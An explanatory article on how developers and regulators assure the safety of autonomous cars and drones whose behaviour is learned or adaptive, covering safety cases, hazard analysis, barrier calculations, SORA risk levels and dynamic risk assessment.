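# Verifying and assuring autonomous road vehicles and drones whose behaviour is learned or adaptive

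## What a safety case is and why learned behaviour strains it

Autonomous road vehicles and drones travel among people without a human at the controls. A car's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task. A drone is an uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), and together with its ground station and radio links it forms an uncrewed aircraft system (UAS). Before either kind of vehicle enters service, its developer has to persuade someone else, usually a regulator or an independent assessor, that it is safe enough. Developers increasingly do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

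*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces safety cases to the British chemical industry of the 1980s, where rules on major accidents required each site to report in writing how it dealt with its hazards. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. A drone descending towards a person is a hazard even if the person steps aside in time. Safety cases became common for self-driving vehicles after 2020, when the American standard UL 4600 appeared.

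Much of the software in these vehicles learned its behaviour from data, and no engineer wrote that behaviour down. Some of this software also changes after approval. Both facts make it harder to apply a method that starts from a written statement of what the system should do.

### A small safety case for a drone

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. Claims are statements about the system that could be true or false. Evidence includes test results, analyses and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. Without it, readers have to guess which danger each test report is about.

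Suppose an imaginary drone lowers parcels into suburban gardens, and the only danger considered is that it hits someone. The top claim might be "The drone is sufficiently safe to people on the ground throughout its working life." Nobody can assess that claim until the developer has described the drone, set out where and when it flies, and defined what rate of injury counts as sufficiently safe. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits this kind of top claim into two claims, that the system is safe inside its defined operating conditions and that it remains safe if it ends up outside them.

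Inside the conditions, the developer can argue hazard by hazard. The drone might lose power over a street, or a parcel might come loose, or someone might walk underneath during the descent. For the last of these, the claim "the drone does not continue its descent towards a person" rests on narrower claims:

- The camera system finds any person within ten metres of the landing point.
- The flight software breaks off the descent whenever the camera system reports a person.
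- The motors can lift a fully loaded drone clear in the height that remains.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A trial on labelled footage would support the claim about the camera system. Tests or a mathematical proof would support the claim about the flight software, and flights in the strongest permitted wind would support the claim about the motors.

Engineers often draw such a case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is the SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021); the SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body. Drawn in GSN, the drone's case would use these symbols:

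| Element | Shape | In the drone's case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | "The flight software breaks off the descent whenever the camera system reports a person" |
| Strategy (a step of reasoning) | Parallelogram | "Argue over each hazard in turn" |
| Solution (a pointer to evidence) | Circle | "Report of the detection trial" |
| Context | Rounded box | "Daylight, wind below 10 metres per second, suburban gardens" |
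| Assumption | Oval marked A | "The list of hazards is complete" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | "Arguing by hazard is accepted practice in aviation" |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond beneath | "The drone remains safe outside its operating conditions" |

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. Loops are not allowed, so no claim can end up supporting itself. The diagram makes two weaknesses in the drone's case easy to find. Nobody has yet argued the branch about flight outside the operating conditions, and the whole hazard-by-hazard strategy depends on an assumption. Hawkins and colleagues address that assumption by marking the list of hazards with a small black square, the GSN sign for a point that needs a separate argument for confidence, and asking the developer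 to show there why the list is good enough.

The SCSC states that using the notation does not establish that the argument is true, a limitation that critics of safety cases make much more of. Good evidence usually doesn't prove the conclusion either. Wagner and Carlan describe the arguments in safety cases as mostly inductive, meaning that true premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it.

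### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements are right for the system's real use. Assurance is all the work of building justified confidence that the system is safe, and the safety case records that work.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a system can pass verification, the check that it meets its requirements, yet fail validation, the check that those requirements are right. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, analysed the aircraft's MCAS function, which pushed the nose down in certain hand-flown manoeuvres. Boeing first designed it to act only when both the angle at which air met the wing and the g-force passed their limits, but later dropped the g-force condition. A single faulty angle sensor could then trigger MCAS in routine flight. Rushby,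 writing while the investigations were still open, believed this had happened in the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes. As far as he could tell, the software did exactly what its requirements specified, and the fault lay in the requirements.

The same thing could happen to the drone on a smaller scale. It could pass every verification test and still be dangerous if its software reliably breaks off the descent when a person is within ten metres, but a gust can carry the drone fifteen metres sideways.

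### The operating conditions and the processing chain

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, including places, speeds, weather and traffic. The term comes from road vehicles. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that roads are fairly structured compared with, say, the inside of people's homes. Gardens are probably closer to homes than to roads in this respect.

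The ODD limits what the developer has to show. A drone that flies only in daylight, for example, needs no evidence about flying at night. In the University of York's *Making the case for safety* (2020), Simon Burton of Bosch lists the claims behind an automated-driving safety case, starting with the ODD. Developers must understand the ODD well enough to specify safe behaviour for the scenarios within it. If they later discover a technical limitation, they can shrink the ODD to exclude the situations it affects.

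Within the ODD, the vehicle turns sensor readings into movement through a chain of four functions. Perception converts camera images, radar and laser returns into a list of objects, such as people and hedges. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning selects a path. Control turns the path into commands to the steering and brakes, or to the drone's motors. An error in one function affects those after it. If perception misses a person on the lawn, prediction can't track them, and planning can work correctly but still choose a path as if the lawn were empty.

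Leahy and colleagues use the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" to show why the chain is hard to verify as a whole. Seeing the pedestrian depends on sensor signals, choosing to stop depends on logic, and stopping depends on brakes and friction. Engineers describe each of these in a different language and can often check each one separately. To verify the complete behaviour, they must also connect the descriptions across those languages, which is much harder.

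Different parts of the chain also suit different checks. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes an uncrewed aircraft with three layers, which from top to bottom are a high-level decision-maker, an autopilot and the physical aircraft. Mathematical proof is practical for the decision-maker because it chooses among a limited number of discrete options. Mathematical analysis and simulation suit the autopilot, and real-world tests suit the hardware. Rushby, at SRI, says learned components are mostly used for perception, although some developers now train prediction and planning too.

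### How engineers assure conventional software

There are settled methods for assuring software that people write by hand. Aviation uses DO-178C, a guideline for airborne software, and the car industry uses ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. ISO 26262 also requires the developer to compile a safety case. The methods have a good record. Rushby at SRI knew of no crash or serious incident in commercial aviation caused by a software fault, not counting bad requirements that the software implemented correctly.

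Engineers first assess how bad a failure would be. In aviation, they rate its severity from catastrophic to no effect on safety, and the rating determines which of five design assurance levels applies, from A (strictest) to E. The level sets how rigorous the later steps must be.

Next they write requirements. One for the drone could read: "When the camera system reports a person within 10 metres of the landing point, the flight software shall command a climb within 0.2 seconds." A programmer implements this in a few lines that compare the reported distance with 10 metres and call the climb routine. The team then records links in both directions between the requirement and those lines. With these links, the team can find requirements that have no code, which are missing functions, and code that has no requirement, which is a concern in an aircraft because it adds a function nobody asked for.

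The team then tests the code and measures how thoroughly the tests exercise it. Under DO-178C, tests at level C must run every statement. At level B they must also run every decision both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change that decision's outcome. If a branch never runs, the team has missed a test, missed a requirement or left in code that should not be there.

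Much of this method's power comes from people being able to read the code. A tester who sees the comparison with ten metres knows that the program runs the same code for a person at four metres as for a person at nine. One test therefore covers a whole class of situations, and the tester knows where that class ends.

### What each step loses when a component is learned

Now apply the same steps to the drone's camera system, where a neural network has learned from labelled images to find people.

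The first difficulty is that the requirement "recognise a pedestrian" has no complete specification. An engineer could try "an upright shape between one and two metres tall, with two legs", but that would miss someone who was in a wheelchair, crouching behind a hedge or lying down. Developers therefore gather many thousands of labelled examples and use a training procedure to adjust the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. The examples serve as part of the specification, but they are only a sample of what the system could encounter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), told a conference of aviation authorities in September that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

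Developers can still write a performance requirement, for instance that the network find 99.9 per cent of people at thirty metres. Such a requirement is useful, but the figure is an average over a set of images. It does not show which people the network will miss, and they might all be small children in dark coats.

Tracing requirements is even harder with a learned component. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains why in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. In ordinary engineering, the designer derives detailed requirements from general ones and can explain how each level covers the one above. With a learned component, the lowest level is the trained network, perhaps thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic, and no one can tie a particular weight to a requirement such as "find the person". The code contains multiplications and additions that would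 look the same in a network that recognised cats. This also makes failure analysis harder, because engineers need to list the ways a part can go wrong before they can follow the consequences. The FAA warns that, for a network, they may be unable to identify the anomalous behaviours at all.

Coverage no longer distinguishes thorough testing from minimal testing. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, observes that almost any image sends numbers through the entire network, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage. A perfect score from one image gives no information about safety.

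A passed test also covers fewer inputs than it did with the hand-written rule, where the tester could see where one class of inputs ended and the next began. A network has such boundaries too, but nobody chose them and they may fall in unexpected places. Burton, in the University of York piece, describes how a few carefully placed stickers, which a human driver would hardly notice, led a camera system to read a stop sign as a 70 km/h speed limit. Networks do not behave at random, though. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a network's outputs are statistically consistent with its training data and that similar inputs generally get similar responses. That general tendency is good enough for most software but is weak evidence in a safety case, particularly when a malicious person can search for the exceptions.

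More testing helps, but covering rare situations takes many more tests. Rushby at SRI had heard of one set of test scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while the other half took 5,287. He also relays a result by the reliability researchers Strigini, Povyakalo and Bishop that quantifies the effect of the lost steps. If scrutiny of the design has made engineers 90 per cent confident that a system contains no faults, and it then runs for *m* hours without failure, they can be reasonably confident of about 10 × *m* further hours without failure. Without the prior confidence, the same *m* hours barely support another *m*. Conventional assurance supplies that confidence, so a developer who can't rely on it needs far more driving or flying to reach the same conclusion.

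The losses are serious but local. The drone as a whole still has a clear requirement not to hit people, and ordinary methods still work for the climb command and the motors. The FAA expects its existing rules for aircraft systems, which require equipment to perform its intended function and designers to limit the effect of failures, to remain adequate for learned components that stay fixed in service. But it considers the detailed guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate for these components. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition of the planned replacement, the machine-learning standard ED-324/ARP6983, covers only the lower assurance levels, C and D, because the drafting group could not agree on guidance for A or B. EUROCAE, its European publisher, still lists it as a draft on its *WG-114* page, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Small drones may fall within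 levels C and D, since the FAA suggests that level D can be appropriate for them even where a failure could lead to loss of control.

### Learned and frozen, or adaptive

A learned component gets its behaviour from training. Adaptive behaviour changes after approval, through adjustment in operation, reconfiguration or a retrained update. Either can occur without the other, and they weaken different parts of the safety case, but people often confuse the two because both involve machine learning.

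If the developer trains the drone's person-detector, freezes it and ships it, the problems described above with requirements, tracing and coverage all remain. But the evidence still applies to the network in use, because the network that flies in October has the same weights as the one that passed the detection trial in March. This holds only if the developer has also checked that moving the network from the training computers to the drone's small processor did not change its outputs.

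A flight controller that retunes itself when a propeller wears presents a different problem. Engineers may have written every equation in it by hand, with requirements, traces and full coverage. But after two hundred flights, its internal settings differ from the ones they tested and from those of the drone next to it in the hangar. The early steps still hold, but the evidence is out of date. A detector that kept learning from each garden it visited would have both problems.

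The FAA makes a related distinction between "learned" AI, which is static in operation, and "learning" AI, which changes as it operates. Designers can assure a static model before release, but they have to repeat the work for each new version, which limits how often they can issue updates. They cannot qualify each version of a system that learns in flight, so they have to assure the learning process itself. The agency regards that as a research topic and will concentrate its first approvals on static models. Vehicles that receive retrained updates have features of both kinds, because each version is static but every update makes the vehicle different from the one described in its existing safety case.

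### Six views of what should carry the argument

Engineers and researchers disagree about what a safety case should mainly rely on when the conventional steps no longer work. The most traditional approach is to list the hazards in advance and set barriers against each one, meaning measures that stop the hazard from arising or from leading to harm. Supporters of dynamic risk assessment would instead have the vehicle estimate the risk of each available action as it moves, and choose accordingly. Specialists in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a model or program has a stated property, want to prove that the vehicle's decisions obey the rules, given the output of its perception system. Another group accepts that the learned controller will stay opaque and relies on a run-time monitor, a separate and simpler component that checks behaviour in operation and can trigger a safe fallback.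 Others seek confidence in the learned component's data and training, which is the approach of the York guidance AMLAS. Some trust measurement most, because they think only counts of crashes, near misses and failures in real operation show the residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safety measures are in place.

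## Listing hazards in advance and building barriers

The classic approach to safety is to list hazards and set barriers at the design stage. Andrzej Wardziński compared this strategy for autonomous vehicles with having the vehicle assess risk as it moves.

The classic approach works well for learned behaviour. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong inside a neural network, but engineers can list the few ways the vehicle around it can fail, without knowing what inside the network would cause them. The vehicle can steer, brake or accelerate too much, too little or at the wrong time. Engineers can then build barriers outside the network, from parts that ordinary methods cover. For example, a stop that keeps the front wheels from turning more than a few degrees works regardless of what the software has learned. Engineers also do this analysis before anyone is at risk, so an assessor can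 dispute it line by line while changes are still easy to make.

### Rating hazards for a road vehicle

The car industry's version is hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which ISO 26262 prescribes. Companies rarely publish the results. An exception is Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, who printed a full analysis for a driverless vehicle that shields road workers on German motorways. It trails the work crew along the hard shoulder at no more than 12 km/h, with no human supervising it. Their analysis had six steps, which look like this for the steering:

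1. List the functions. One of them is steering along the hard shoulder.
2. Ask how each function could malfunction. The vehicle might steer when it should not.
3. Name the resulting hazard. The vehicle moves sideways without warning.
4. Combine the hazard with driving situations. The vehicle enters the right-hand lane and a car hits it.
5. Rate each combination.
6. Write a safety goal against it. The vehicle must not cross the hard-shoulder markings.

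The second step depends on imagination, so engineers use prompts. Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, examined every function of a driverless van system under four headings: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. NHTSA (2018), the US road-safety regulator, combined similar prompts with two other methods to analyse a lane-centring system. One works upwards from failures of individual parts, and the other looks for unsafe commands that can occur even when no part has failed.

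For the fifth step, ISO 26262 has three scales. Severity runs from 0 to 3, exposure (how often the situation arises) from 0 to 4, and controllability from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the people involved can hardly avoid the harm. The standard gives the result in a table, but adding the three numbers leads to the same answer. A total of 7 means automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest. Anything lower, or a zero on any scale, gives "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough. Four of the ratings by Stolte and colleagues show the range:

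| Scenario | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driver is taking the vehicle to the site and the steering turns by itself | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| The vehicle is standing on the hard shoulder, rolls slowly into the traffic lane, and a car hits it | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| The vehicle fails to stop while someone is standing between it and a broken-down car | 2 | 2 | 1 | QM |
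| The vehicle stops without cause on an acceleration lane and a car runs into it | 2 | 4 | 0 | QM |

The severity and controllability scores are expert opinion, and they are useful mostly for showing designers what to change. In early rounds, the goal of staying inside the hard-shoulder markings was rated level D, so the sensors, control logic and steering all had to meet the strictest requirements. The team then added a separate goal that limited how far the wheels could turn in automated operation, so that a faulty vehicle would drift into the lane slowly enough for other drivers to react. The new goal was rated D and the original dropped to B. As a result, the strictest requirements applied to a simple function that engineers can test thoroughly, and those for the perception system, the part most likely to involve learning, were relaxed.

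### The bow-tie diagram

Aviation makes wide use of the bow-tie diagram, which has one event in the middle, with causes fanning out to the left and outcomes to the right. Clothier, Denney and Pai (2022), in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*, define its parts and apply them to NASA trials in California's Central Valley, where several small drones flew beyond their pilots' sight in airspace shared with crop-dusters and light aircraft.

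| Part | Meaning | In the California trials |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A normal activity that can do harm if people lose control of it | Drones flying beyond their pilots' sight |
| Threat | A possible direct cause of the central event | A crewed aircraft enters the drones' area, or a drone leaves it |
| Prevention barrier | A measure that makes the central event less likely | Radar surveillance, avoidance manoeuvres, an independent way to abort the flight |
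| Central event | The moment of losing control | A drone and a crewed aircraft come too close |
| Recovery barrier | A measure that acts after the central event | Last-moment action by the pilot |
| Consequence | The harm itself | A mid-air collision |
| Escalation factor | A condition that weakens a barrier | Bad weather |

The same event can have different roles in different diagrams. The arrival of a crewed aircraft is a threat in this one but the central event in another, which traces why such aircraft stray into the area. In *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, Denney, Pai and Whiteside warn that engineers who draw each diagram separately may underestimate the total risk, because the same event can arise from several hazards. Their software joins the diagrams into one network and flags any control that appears twice on the same path, for instance when designers count one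 radar as both prevention and recovery. The FAA approved the California flights based on this case. As far as Denney and colleagues knew, this was the first US approval to fly several drones beyond sight over populated land in shared airspace.

### What several barriers add up to

Bow-ties also help calculate how likely an accident is. For a single path, Denney and colleagues multiply the probability of the threat by the probabilities that the barriers fail. Where several paths lead to the same event, they combine the results. For two independent paths with probabilities *p* and *q*, the combined probability is *p* + *q* − *pq*.

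Suppose that a crewed aircraft strays into a drone's airspace once in every thousand hours, a rate of 10⁻³ per hour. Three barriers stand between that event and a collision, and they fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. If they fail independently, the accident rate is

10⁻³ × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Even the best of these barriers fails one time in fifty, but together they reduce the rate by a factor of ten thousand. This makes the approach useful for learned components, because a detector that nobody could show to be nearly perfect can still serve as one barrier among several.

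Now suppose that some shared cause, such as fog or a power cut, defeats all three barriers in 1 per cent of events. The rate becomes

10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is a hundred times worse. For a fleet that flies a million hours a year, it is the difference between one accident in ten years and ten accidents every year. Improving the individual barriers barely helps, because the shared cause alone accounts for almost the whole figure. To get back to within a factor of two of the original rate, engineers would have to reduce the shared cause to one event in ten thousand. At this rate of events, that is one occurrence in ten million flight hours, far more than most operators will ever log.

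Operators therefore have to argue for independence, since they can seldom measure it. Clothier and colleagues call it a key assumption in computing residual risk. In their California case, they defend it for surveillance and avoidance by citing separate implementations and different data sources, and by analysing possible common causes of failure. The argument is harder to make for two learned detectors, which may well miss the same people if both were trained on the same images.

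### NASA's case for flying without observers

*Safety Case for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (Coldsnow, Glaab and colleagues, 2023) sets out a later and much longer case, for flights at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. Up to five drones would fly at once, with at most three beyond sight. They would stay below 400 feet, in the controlled airspace of the neighbouring air force base.

American flight rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. Langley already had permission to fly drones out of their pilots' sight as long as observers on the ground kept watch. NASA asked the FAA to let radar, position signals from aircraft and a shared display in a control room replace those observers. The team planned to move the drone's operator from the field to the control room first, then the safety officer, and to remove the observers only after both had practised working from the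 displays.

The case lists eleven hazards, from mid-air collision to battery fires and crew fatigue, and eight groups of barriers. Several of these protect crewed aircraft:

- Drones may fly beyond sight only while the base's control tower is open, and the tower keeps crewed aircraft at 900 feet or higher.
- Cloud must be no lower than 2,000 feet, so that no aircraft has a reason to circle low before landing.
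- Radar looks for intruders at least five miles out, which gives about two minutes' warning of a light aircraft.
- Pilots must be able to land every drone within 120 seconds.
- Software on board can steer the drone away from traffic, as a backup to the pilot.

The two minutes of warning leave no margin beyond the 120 seconds for landing, although a pilot would normally descend to a lower holding height instead, which is quicker. The radar evidence was also incomplete, because the team still had to make test flights to confirm that it met its target of tracking light aircraft within five nautical miles more than 95 per cent of the time.

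A working group rated each hazard with and without the barriers, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4. With the barriers, the rating for collision with a crewed aircraft improved from 1 to 3, with severity still in the top class and probability one class lower. The rating for an unrecoverable failure of a drone or its ground station improved from 2 to 3, although the published table lists the same severity and probability before and after. Such ratings are useful for deciding who must sign off a risk, but they should not be read as measurements.

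The hazard list also contains a shared cause like the one in the calculation above. A GPS failure could leave a drone unable to navigate and, at the same time, make it harder for the surveillance system to locate it. NASA's answer was to check the satellite signal before take-off and halt flights if it degraded.

Most of Langley's barriers are people, procedures and radar, so the case provides little evidence about assuring learned behaviour. It does show how much of the safety can come from outside the aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL, a university research laboratory, found the same in simulations of drone traffic, where combining checks for overlapping routes before take-off with alerts to operators when a drone strayed greatly reduced the risk of mid-air collision. That finding helped shape the FAA's proposed rule on drone flights beyond the operator's sight.

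### Separate cases for the airspace and the drone

NASA controlled both the drones and the range at Langley, but the body in charge of a city's airspace will know little about the drones that other people want to fly there. *Interlocking Safety Cases for Unmanned Autonomous Systems in Urban Environments* (Vierhauser, Bayley and colleagues, 2018) proposes splitting the safety argument in two. Safety specialists write a thorough safety case for the airspace, including the assumptions it makes about every drone flying there. Each drone's developer then writes a smaller case to show that the drone meets those assumptions.

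The two cases connect at set points. Some assumptions need only one automatic check, when the drone enters. Others, such as regular position reporting, need checking throughout the flight, so a run-time monitor is one of the barriers. A few are too complex to check automatically, perhaps because different drones achieve the same thing with different technology. For these, the developer must supply a full argument in advance. The airspace also keeps a reputation score for each drone. If a drone repeatedly fails to report its position, the controllers can keep other drones further away from it, order it out or refuse it entry next time.

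*Interlocking Safety Cases for Unmanned Autonomous Systems in Shared Airspaces* (Vierhauser, Bayley and colleagues, 2019) describes airspace safety cases for two drone systems and tests of the approach in simulation and with real drones outdoors. The approach worked for specifying and monitoring safety constraints, but the 2018 proposal includes no automatic analysis of the complex arguments. Investigators could use those arguments to hold the operator to account after an accident, but this would not protect people on the ground. The case for a learned detector would probably rest on one of these arguments, since an airspace computer cannot check at the boundary whether the detector finds people reliably.

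### How SORA assigns risk levels

Few small operators could write a case on NASA's scale. In Europe, many of them use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). *Agile Model-Based Development and Safety Assessment for Light UAVs* (Kaiser, Diefenbach and colleagues, 2025) describes SORA as a simplified scheme that often guides the assurance of light drones. It was developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, who have in effect already done the first part of the hazard analysis. The authorities assume that the operator may lose control of the drone, and consider who could be hit on the ground and in the air.

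In version 2.5, from 2024, the ground risk class depends on the drone's size, its speed and how many people are below. A drone up to one metre across, flying at up to 25 metres per second, starts in class 1 over an area that the operator keeps clear of outsiders. It starts in class 4 where there are between 50 and 500 people per square kilometre, class 5 between 500 and 5,000, and class 7 above 50,000. Operators can lower the class, for example by fitting a parachute or by showing that most people will be indoors. The air risk class runs from a to d and depends on how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft in that airspace.

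Together the two classes determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. Ground classes up to 2 require level I, and classes 3 to 7 require levels II to VI respectively. Air classes a, b, c and d require levels I, II, IV and VI. The higher of the two levels applies. An operation whose ground class stays above 7 falls outside SORA.

A small parcel drone flying over a suburb of 3,000 people per square kilometre has a ground class of 5. If its air class is c, either class alone is enough to require level IV. A parachute that lowers the ground class to 4 therefore doesn't lower the level by itself. If the operator can also show that helicopters rarely fly there, the air class drops to b and the level falls to III.

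The level then determines how rigorously the operator must meet a list of safety objectives for design, maintenance, crew training and similar matters. The operator's own declaration is enough when the demands are lightest, but an independent body has to check when they are heaviest. SORA gives small firms a ready-made but coarse hazard list. The level is the same whether the drone's software was written by hand or learned from data.

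### Hazards that nobody listed

If the hazard list for the garden-delivery drone omits washing lines, no one will have designed a barrier against them. The calculations won't reveal the omission either, because they cover only listed events. General-purpose barriers reduce this problem. A parachute, for example, helps after a loss of power from any cause, but only if something recognises the emergency and releases the parachute.

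Stolte and colleagues cite a rule for deciding when to stop looking for hazards. Experts challenge every line of the list, and if they find no further scenario that needs a new safety goal, the list is probably complete. This check relies on the same kind of imagination that produced the list, and Stolte and colleagues warn that relying on experts alone could lead to missed scenarios and unsafe systems. The same research group tried a more systematic method in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018), combining the vehicle's skills and possible malfunctions with descriptions of the scene. This method produces a far longer list, and people still have to judge every entry by hand.

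A list of hazards in open traffic has no natural end. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, call the number of situations "virtually infinite" unless the ODD is very limited. They also find that the ratings are circular. HARA treats exposure as a fact about the world, but a self-driving car's own decisions partly determine which situations it meets. With a human driver, brakes that have weakened to 4 metres per second squared are a hazard because the driver expects more. An automated system that detects the weakness can slow down and leave more room. How often it needs to brake hard therefore depends on its own driving, which the analysis is supposed to assess.

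Warg and colleagues propose starting from outcomes instead of a list of situations. Society sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as deaths, serious injuries and minor damage. Engineers then sort all possible incidents into types that cover every case without overlapping, for instance collisions with a pedestrian above and below 10 km/h. Each type becomes a safety goal with its own permitted frequency, and the combined contribution of all types to each class of consequence must stay below that class's maximum. The list of safety goals is complete because the types cover every possible incident, but the developer still has to find out what could cause each type and show that its frequency stays within the limit.

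HARA produces far fewer safety goals than hazardous scenarios. For the hard-shoulder vehicle, *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017) gives 59 hazardous scenarios but only 17 safety goals, and NHTSA's analysis of lane centring ended with five goals. Having fewer goals helps with steering and brakes, but much less with perception. One of the 17 goals is to detect and react to "relevant obstacles", and which obstacles are relevant still depends on the endless variety of situations on the road.

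It is better to narrow the ODD until the list of hazards is manageable. Pandey and colleagues studied vans that move around a parcel depot, between washing bays, chargers and loading docks. They identified eight hazardous events, all ending in a collision with a pedestrian, and set six safety goals. Below 10 mph, with people kept out of the vehicles' area, five of the goals need only ordinary quality management and the sixth needs level A. At up to 25 mph, with people walking freely, three of them rise to level C. They therefore recommend starting at low speed in a closed area and extending the conditions later.

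The hard-shoulder project made the same trade-off. Its vehicle was originally meant to use the right-hand traffic lane to get around obstacles, but the team dropped this plan because it was too difficult with the resources available.

Even a short list needs checking, though. The depot requirements let a van keep driving for three seconds after it loses contact with the control system. The stated reason is that a van at 15 mph covers 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its own sensors, but it actually covers about 20 metres. A reader can catch this kind of mistake in a list of eight events.

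The low ratings also apply only while these conditions are met. If a worker walks through an open gate, the depot is no longer a controlled area, so the gate is itself one of the barriers. The same conditions would be hard to meet on city streets, which have no gates and where few passengers would want a car limited to 12 km/h.

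## Letting the vehicle judge risk as it moves

Engineers can't set the conditions on an open street in advance. In dynamic risk assessment, the vehicle observes those conditions as it moves and uses them to weigh the risk of each action.

Letting the vehicle judge risk is most useful when every option is dangerous. Suppose the parcel drone has a geofence, a software boundary that keeps it away from a school. This works on a normal day, but if a motor fails during the school holidays, the nearest empty ground may be the playground, and the geofence would force the drone to land on a busy road instead. A drone that could compare the risks of the two landings would choose the playground.

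The approach also suits learned software. The vehicle estimates risk from what an action would do to the people nearby, so it can assess a planner's proposed action even if nobody understands how the planner works. Nobody needs to have listed washing lines as a hazard either, as long as the drone detects that something is in its way.

### Wardziński's proposal

Wardziński developed the idea in three papers. In the first, from 2006, he argued that safety in an open environment requires reliable situation awareness (roughly, the vehicle's knowledge of what is around it and what may happen next), action planning and prediction of what other vehicles and objects will do. Engineers also have to consider how certain and complete the information is, and how far the vehicle can trust its sources. He proposed that the vehicle continually assess its situation, and presented this approach for a simple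 simulated vehicle.

Two years later, Wardziński (2008) applied risk assessment to motion planning in *Dynamic risk assessment in autonomous vehicles motion planning*. He describes the traditional approach as dividing the surroundings into safe and unsafe areas and keeping the vehicle out of the unsafe ones. His control system instead assesses the risk of the current situation and of the situations it predicts, and plans the vehicle's movement accordingly. He discusses two simulated scenarios and addresses the uncertainty of the risk assessment and the need for vehicles to cooperate.

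Wardziński's *Safety Assurance Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2008) compares this approach with predefined hazards and barriers. He analyses how each applies to autonomous vehicles and which strategies developers could use to argue that the vehicles are safe.

### From perception to a choice

A vehicle that works this way perceives and predicts like any other, but it then plans in three steps, which it repeats many times a minute:

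1. It lists the actions open to it.
2. For each action, it multiplies the probability of harm by the severity of that harm.
3. It takes the action with the lowest result.

In this example with invented numbers, a car follows a cyclist on a narrow road, with another car behind it. Severity is scored from 0 to 10.

| Action | What could go wrong | Probability | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
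| Pass | The car hits the cyclist | 0.002 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Follow | The cyclist falls and the car cannot stop in time | 0.0005 | 8 | 0.004 |
| Slow down | The car behind runs into it | 0.001 | 2 | 0.002 |

The car slows down. If the driver behind is looking at a phone and the true chance of being hit from behind is 0.004, slowing has an expected harm of 0.008, twice that of following, so the car has made the wrong choice.

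Slowing stops being the better choice once the chance of being hit from behind exceeds 0.002, so an error by a factor of two is enough to make the car choose wrongly. The decision not to pass is much less sensitive to error, because passing would be as safe as slowing appeared to be only if the car had overestimated the danger of passing tenfold. An assessor therefore needs to know more than the average error of the estimates, because a small error is much more likely to change the decision when the options carry similar risks.

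The severity scores matter just as much, and no sensor can measure them. If the designers had given a rear-end collision a 4 instead of a 2, slowing and following would have been rated equally risky. The scores also determine how danger is shared between the cyclist and the people in the two cars. In a talk for SafeTRANS, a German association concerned with safety-critical systems, Rasmus Adler of the research institute Fraunhofer IESE calls this artificial morality. He wants research into how to engineer it to agree with the values of individuals and society.

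### Calculating the risk of an action

A real planner doesn't have one probability per action. It has a spread of places where each road user might be, and each possible collision has its own severity. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as expected severity. For the automated car and one other road user, it is

*R* = ∫ *s*(*θ*, *v*ₑ, *v*ₒ) *p*(**z**) d**z**,

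where **z** stands for the other road user's position, heading and speed. The function *p* gives how probable each combination is, and *s* gives the severity of a collision at heading *θ* and speeds *v*ₑ and *v*ₒ. The integral covers only combinations in which the two vehicles touch.

To calculate this quickly, Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each vehicle with overlapping circles. The severity of a collision can then depend on which circles touch, which matters because a car's side protects people less well than its front. The circles extend slightly beyond the vehicle's real outline, so the calculated probability of a collision is never too low. The calculation is fast enough for real-time planning.

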